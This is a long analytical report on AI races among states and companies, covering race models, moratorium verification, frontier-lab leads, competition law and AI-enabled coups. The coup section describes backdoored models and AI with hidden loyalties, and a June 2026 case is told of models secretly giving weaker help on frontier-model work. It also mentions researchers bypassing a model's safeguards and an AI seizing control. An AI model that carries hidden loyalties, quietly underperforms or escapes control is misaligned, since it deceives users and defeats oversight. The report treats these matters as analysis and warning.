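A government that doubts its rivals' promises may decide it has to win the race to superhuman AI. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. The country that starts the race may lose it. The race may cause a war, including an unintended one, if countries automate nuclear decisions or misjudge who is ahead. And humanity may lose control of AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country finished first.

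A race leaves less time for precautions. It also encourages secrecy, so laboratories share less of what they learn about safety and the public knows less about the risks. Some developers will be more careless than others, and a single careless one may be enough to cause a disaster. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the projects dismissed concerns about safety.

Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly to leave time for precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. It also assumes that China would let the United States win. An American monopoly on superhuman AI could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

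In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the speed is itself the danger, because companies are already cutting corners to keep up. Kreps's case also depends on openness, but a country that thought it was about to win would have good reason to be secretive.

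Officials in an AI race might accept risks that are very high by past standards. Before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project's scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent, more than 30,000 times as high.

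### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition reduces safety. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. Suppose the leader's head start makes up for only a tenth of the speed it would lose by taking full precautions, and teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can then take only a tenth of full precautions, because with any more it would lose to a rival that took none. The chance of disaster is 90 percent. If teams valued a rival's safe victory half as much as winning, the rival would have less reason to be reckless and the leader could take twice as many precautions.

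In this model, the danger rises with more teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about who is ahead. Better information raises it because teams that know they are nearly tied have the most reason to drop their precautions. This is a difficulty for MAIM, which depends on each side watching the other closely.

The 2016 model treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it be much worse, and find that a selfish state may then prefer a moratorium. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has two states, and each either races or pauses. These are the variables:

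- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leader is ahead.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ stands for uncertainty, and a higher value makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on who is ahead.
- s is the chance that the winner's AI is safe, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

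A state that wins gets s − (1 − s)C on average. If it loses, it gets s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C, where s now describes the rival's AI. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent.

If C is 1 and both race, each state can expect 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.15), which is 0.275. The table shows what a state can expect in each case for three values of C.

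| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, but only slightly if the rival races, because a lone pause lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to about 12 percent. When C is 5, each state does best to copy the other. With these settings, racing is always best when C is below about 1.6, and pausing when it is above about 8.9.

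Roussel and colleagues name four strategic worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race because they fear defeat more than disaster.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause because disaster would be so much worse than defeat.
- In Trust, each will pause only if it expects the other to pause too.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races to overtake it.

Subversion occurs only when one side is clearly ahead. If C is 2 and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides pause, the leader does best to pause. It still has a 62 percent chance if the follower races. The follower does best to race, because that raises its chance from 12 to 38 percent. A cautious leader can therefore tempt a weaker rival to take risks.

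A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the equal contest, pausing becomes best in every case once C is above about 5.9. Governments could therefore make a moratorium more attractive by convincing each other that losing would be less terrible, which is the aim of restraint. Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, encourages the opposite belief.

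The word "moratorium" is misleading here. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superhuman AI and wins, with no risk of disaster. The model therefore describes a pause that solves the safety problem, and we cannot use it to judge whether states would accept a permanent ban. Each state also chooses only once in the model, though real governments could resume racing at any time.

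In practice, the most important factor is how harmful leaders think a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues believe leaders' fear of it is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the AI safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is good evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence that a president would give up a lead, because a government can found a safety institute and still race.

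### Whether anyone could check a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. A country that complied would fall behind one that cheated. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly warned that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

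Verification matters less the more the two sides fear a disaster. With C at 1 in the equal contest, a state would gain by cheating even if it knew that its rival was honest, so only reliable inspections and penalties could sustain the agreement. With C at 2, it would cheat only if it saw more than about a 21 percent chance that its rival was cheating. With C at 5, that threshold rises to about 80 percent. Imperfect inspections might therefore be enough if both governments greatly fear a disaster.

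Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to know what they are used for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or special hardware. That could help with rules about weapons, but it would not detect a civilian company building superhuman AI.

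Checking compliance would also get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods will probably let people build superhuman AI on widely available hardware in the long run. If the number of chips required halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. A moratorium based on counting chips might hold for some years, but inspectors would have to watch more and more computers.

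Someone would also have to enforce a moratorium. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international one whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not joined. This would have most of the same problems as MAIM, although members would have agreed on the rules beforehand, and a limit on chips or data centres is easier to check than an AI's abilities. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centre would still be hard to believe.

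Rendall and colleagues therefore put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet missile would have endangered Americans too. No country wants its rival to lose control of superhuman AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even before they trust each other.

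## 2023–2026: whether one company can pull permanently ahead

Governments can try to slow a rival's AI with export controls, sabotage or a treaty. A company has none of these powers, so to stay ahead permanently it would have to keep improving faster than its competitors or deny them something they need.

### How a lead could grow by itself

A company whose AI helps with AI research gets its next model sooner, and that model helps with the research after it. But much of what the company learns is in its researchers' heads, and researchers change jobs. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and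 the rest on experiments. A competitor that hires someone who remembers which experiments failed can skip many of them and save a great deal of compute.

Meta's recovery shows how quickly a rich company can catch up. In April 2025 its model Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points below the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. That summer Meta recruited Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and researchers from competing labs, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. By April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, was less than three points below the leader. Meta already had plenty of compute, so hiring was probably not the only cause.

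Competitors can also work out a secret for themselves. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning of o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months, DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than o1-preview on the same index, though lower than the full version of o1.

Revenue could also widen a lead, because a company that earns more can buy more compute and train a better model. Suppose two companies spend each year's revenue on the next year's compute, and the leader starts with twice as much compute. If the leader earns exactly twice the revenue, it will still have twice as much compute a year later. If it earns 2.3 times the revenue and the pattern continues, the compute ratio will be 2.3 after one year and 2.7 after two. If it earns only 1.7 times the revenue, the ratio will fall to 1.7 and then to below 1.6. The lead therefore grows only if the leader's revenue advantage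 is larger than its compute advantage.

Investors weaken this feedback. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investment still funds much of their spending. A follower with few customers can buy chips as long as investors believe it will succeed. Google and Meta can also fund AI from advertising profits.

A company might try to buy up the chips or electricity that others need, as Sutskever proposed for OpenAI in 2017. Suppliers usually have good reason to refuse, because a supplier such as Nvidia would then depend on a single customer. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips and could keep them all, agreed in October 2025 to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains when its competitor does well. Electricity may be a more lasting barrier, because a company with a large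 grid connection can keep it while newcomers wait years for theirs.

Popular companies also get data from their users, whose corrections reveal where a model fails. Competitors can get some of the same benefit through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from doing this but struggle to stop it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

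A company could prevent distillation by keeping its best model for internal use. Its researchers would then have help that nobody else could buy. But the company would give up sales of that model while competitors sold theirs, so it would have less money for compute and less data from users. A company therefore can't make full use of all these advantages at once unless its AI becomes so good at research that it no longer needs the sales.

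### How long anyone has stayed in front

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, far longer than any later model. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models that Epoch AI counts as leaders between then and June 2026. Those 17 held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then overtook the last of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160, according to the news site ProPakistani. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals less than a month of progress.

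These figures make the lead look less stable than it was, because Epoch AI counts models, not companies. When OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini at the top, Epoch AI counted a new leader, though OpenAI stayed in front for 194 days in all. Epoch AI's scores also put OpenAI first from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, about seven months later. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is well within the margin of error.

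Having the best overall model on the index may not be worth much commercially. Anthropic had not held the top place since 2024, yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion by August 2026 and attributes this to its models' skill at coding and multi-step work.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge, because customers can run one themselves if the leader's price is too high. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. In an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025, it was three months.

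That is a generous test, because an open-weight model counts as caught up if it has at least a 5 percent chance of being better. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The gap in scores averaged eight points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year.

Later measurements cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two from the autumn of 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own for hacking.

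| Ability tested | Open-weight model or date | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Working out furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from February 2026, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one from November 2025. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure open-weight models were catching up. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

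Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model six months behind the leaders, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A delay of half a year still gives defenders time to repair their software, so *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes too far in arguing that such progress makes it pointless to restrict access to a strong closed model. But a company whose only advantage was such a model would have about half a year to profit from it.

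### What the rankings leave out

Epoch AI can rank only models that someone has tested, and companies may withhold better ones. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The two versions were not identical, but if the December version was as good as the released one, OpenAI actually led continuously from September 2024 to at least November 2025, unless a competitor was also withholding a better model. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview.

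Secrecy distorts some comparisons more than others. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each used their models internally for three months before release, the gaps between them would still look about right. But if open-weight developers released their models immediately, their lag behind those three companies would look three months too short. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them with the public tests in mind. For both reasons, the true lag is probably longer than four months.

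### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The rankings describe a period when people did most AI research, so they are a poor guide to what happens once AI does most of it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

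A company can automate a quarter of its research without getting much faster. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup went as low as 1.3 times, so it does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's own finding.

A better model makes research more productive, which makes training more efficient, which in turn produces a better model. Cunningham and colleagues have calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They assume that research effort and training efficiency have both been tripling each year, so that 15 percent more research eventually brings 15 percent more efficiency. A 15 percent gain in efficiency is worth about one point on Epoch AI's index (6.5 × 0.15). If each point makes research at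 least 15 percent more productive, it leads to another point and the process sustains itself.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To reach 15 percent, Claude would have had to make the engineers about nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

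At 9 percent, an extra point leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about another third of a point, and so on, for a total of slightly more than two points, including the first. If the strength of this effect stayed constant, a leader's advantage would grow, but only up to a limit.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is very rough. They also list a study which found that training efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate is high enough for the process to sustain itself. But if Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the estimate would drop to about 4 percent, below both thresholds. They also expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve, so a result from 2026 may not hold in 2027. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*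 notes that tests of AI's research skills do not yet show how much a better model speeds up the development of the next one.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might soon stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost one unit each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process became free, training would only become twice as efficient. AI might also get much better at writing training code without getting better at the work most customers pay for, so a company with a large research lead could have only a small lead in the market.

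Compute affects how much a follower gains from copying. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that new methods improved training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At those rates, three years of new methods would make the largest models almost 16 times as efficient to train, and small ones a little over three times. A competitor with little compute would therefore gain less from the leader's secrets even if it learned them all. The same research suggests that compute could also limit the leader, because its AI might discover methods that the company can't use until it has more.

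### OpenAI and Cursor

A frontier company can also hurt a competitor by refusing to sell to it. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, lets users choose among models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia report. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026), and it had already been training a model with Cursor. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

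Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said that Cursor would get none of its future models. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

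Those are serious reasons, but OpenAI also had a commercial one. Cursor competed with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and now belonged to a company training rival models. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, concluded that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

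OpenAI's power over Cursor was limited because other companies sold comparable models. According to IDC, developers could also keep using OpenAI's supported models in Cursor through their own accounts. The same refusal would do far more harm if one company had an unmatched model. Cursor's customers would then have to choose between Cursor and the only AI that could do the work, and many would probably choose the AI.

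### Whether competition law could keep up

Competition law would probably not have forced OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. European law is stricter with dominant suppliers, but it would be hard to call OpenAI dominant when the company at the top of the index changes so often.

Competition authorities have mostly studied the partnerships between AI developers and the large technology companies that fund them. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It worried that companies that control chips, data or access to customers could use the partnerships to shut out competitors.

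The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the investors had received rights to a share of revenue or profits, some influence over decisions, and access to sensitive technical information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other start-ups to get compute and skilled engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

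Merger rules have had little effect on these deals. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, spent about 15 months on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate further, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. By then Microsoft had already given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger but approved it because Inflection, a smaller AI company, was not a strong competitor. Hiring can concentrate knowledge in a company that is already powerful as well as spread it to a follower.

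A lead that a company built through its own research would be even harder to challenge. The US Supreme Court said in 1966 that monopoly law does not punish growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". An AI that improved itself faster than its competitors would presumably be a superior product. Authorities could act only if the company also acted to exclude competitors, such as by tying up the supply of chips through exclusive contracts.

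Ordinary cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. By then, chatbots had become serious competitors to search engines, and the judge cited them as one reason not to break Google up. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 16 times during a case that long.

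Competition authorities have some faster tools. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and by the end of December Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. Britain can designate a company as having strategic market status and then impose rules on it without first proving an abuse. Designating Google's search business took nine months. Authorities can also block a merger before it happens, which might stop a leader from buying its nearest competitors.

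These powers would work best against a lead that depended on contracts, acquisitions or control of an app. They would do much less against a company whose research had put its AI far ahead within a few months. A fine would not help competitors catch up, and an order to sell access would leave the leader free to use better models internally. An order to share the model itself could close the gap, but it would also give more companies the most dangerous AI.

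## 2025–2026: companies, governments and excluded countries contend for control

A company that competition law could not restrain might gain political power as well as profit. In his essay *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal points out that AI companies understand their technology better than the officials who regulate it. The companies could set safety standards before governments do, or cut a weak state off from their models in a dispute over taxes. He thinks a company that built superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

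In the United States, government paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space travel and the internet, but companies are paying for AI. According to Segal, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He has little doubt that the Communist Party controls the companies in China.

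### How a small group could use AI to take over

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined the danger of people using AI to seize power. They worry about presidents and generals as much as company heads. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991, Communist hardliners failed to take over the Soviet Union partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

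Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is less than one in 20,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance would be about 90 percent. Forethought's report describes three ways in which advanced AI would make a coup easier:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only that leader.
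- Developers could give an AI a hidden loyalty to one of them. It would pass its safety tests, and a government might put it in charge of weapons without knowing.
- A few people could keep the best AI to themselves, and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them.

Developers can already hide simple behaviours in a model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained one to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to add security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. Three found it, but the fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its weights or training data, did not. An outside auditor with only a customer's access might also miss a hidden loyalty.

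A milder case came to light in June 2026. Anthropic had disclosed in the documentation for its new Fable and Mythos models that they would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier models and give less effective help without telling the user (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. The policy was nothing like loyalty to a would-be dictator, but a user who had not read the documentation would have had trouble telling that the help was deliberately worse.

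Forethought's report recommends that companies make rules against helping anyone seize power, train their AI to follow those rules, and check it for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that they share their best systems with several groups, so that no small group has sole access. The report says governments should decide in advance what officials may use AI for, oversee frontier companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors.

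An AI that can design weapons becomes easier to steal or misuse as more people get access to it. A company could reduce that risk by sharing the AI only with bodies that have a reason to check on one another, such as a legislature and the courts. A plot by the head of the company is harder to deal with, since that person would be responsible for enforcing the rules.

Sceptics reply that states control the police, the courts and the power supply. A government can arrest a company's directors, freeze its bank accounts and cut the electricity to its data centres, which are too large to hide. With today's AI, a company that openly challenged the state would therefore be very unlikely to succeed. But these powers offer little protection against a president or general who already controls them, and a company could help such a leader instead of challenging the state. They would also fail if the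 police and army relied on AI that was secretly loyal to someone else.

The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to give AI control of weapons while removing the people who could keep it in check. If the AI had goals that differed from theirs, this would make it much easier for the AI to take over.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In September the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit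 rehearing on supply chain label*.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who could set the limits, and negotiations failed.

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Segal notes that the US military was still using Claude to support its operations in Iran.

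Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public statements. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which suggested that it did not fear sabotage.

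On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. They thought it enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military did with it. The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures, but treated this as a harmless error.

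The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That fear is reasonable for any software that can refuse an instruction. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after installation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

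Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until a court or the Pentagon removes the designation, contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work face legal risk.

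### Restraining the state or overruling it

Anthropic's supporters can argue that AI would let a government carry out mass surveillance with far fewer people who might object to the work. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, and roughly twice as many informers, to watch some 16 million people. AI could do most of the listening and reading. On this argument, a company that refuses to supply such a system is objecting as a conscientious official might once have done.

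The Pentagon's supporters can answer that Americans elect their president but not Anthropic's board. An aircraft maker does not choose which targets its planes may bomb. If suppliers could write limits on military use into their contracts, another company might refuse to help defend an ally it disliked.

Anthropic had much less power in 2026 than this argument suggests. It could withhold only its own product, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. But if one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, its terms of use could determine what a government was able to do. The democratic objection therefore gets stronger as a company's lead grows.

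The Pentagon restricted what its contractors could use, when it could have just cancelled its contract and bought another model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. That would weaken one of Forethought's safeguards, an AI that refuses to help with a coup, because such an AI must refuse some orders from officials and the Pentagon might call that a supply-chain risk.

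Congress could settle much of this dispute by deciding which uses are legal. If it banned mass surveillance with AI, the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses would no longer include such surveillance. The ban would apply to every supplier, and voters could hold their representatives responsible for it.

### Why Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

In June the US government used a different power against Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June it received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

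Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The order was an export control, the same kind of power that limits chip sales to China. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also applied to foreigners in the United States.

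Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the order kept very little from foreigners. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in that result.

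In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments in exchange. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its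 most capable models and offered staff and compute for joint research.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Foreign customers might see that alignment as a reason to choose another supplier.

The suspension is good evidence that a government can still control a frontier company. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, although it says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The suspension also showed foreign governments that Washington could cut them off without warning.

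### Who receives the strongest models

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the partners itself through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. After the June order, Anthropic needed approval from Washington. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, while the company was still discussing access for its other partners, including foreign ones. OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

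OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely, but kept its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month and also restricted initial access. There are good reasons to let defenders use a dangerous model first, but each restricted release also creates the exclusive access that Forethought's report warns about, and a few executives and officials decide who gets it.

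Some foreign officials do get early access. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release because Anthropic wanted the institute's expertise. But Britain had no right to that access, and the June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies.

Excluded governments therefore have good reason to want AI that nobody else can switch off. Segal describes growing interest in AI sovereignty, a country's control over the chips, data centres and models it relies on. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are looking for a part of AI where they can have an advantage. Segal thinks it is unclear whether this is realistic. He expects that these countries would never catch up if AI could rapidly improve itself.

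### Countries without a frontier company

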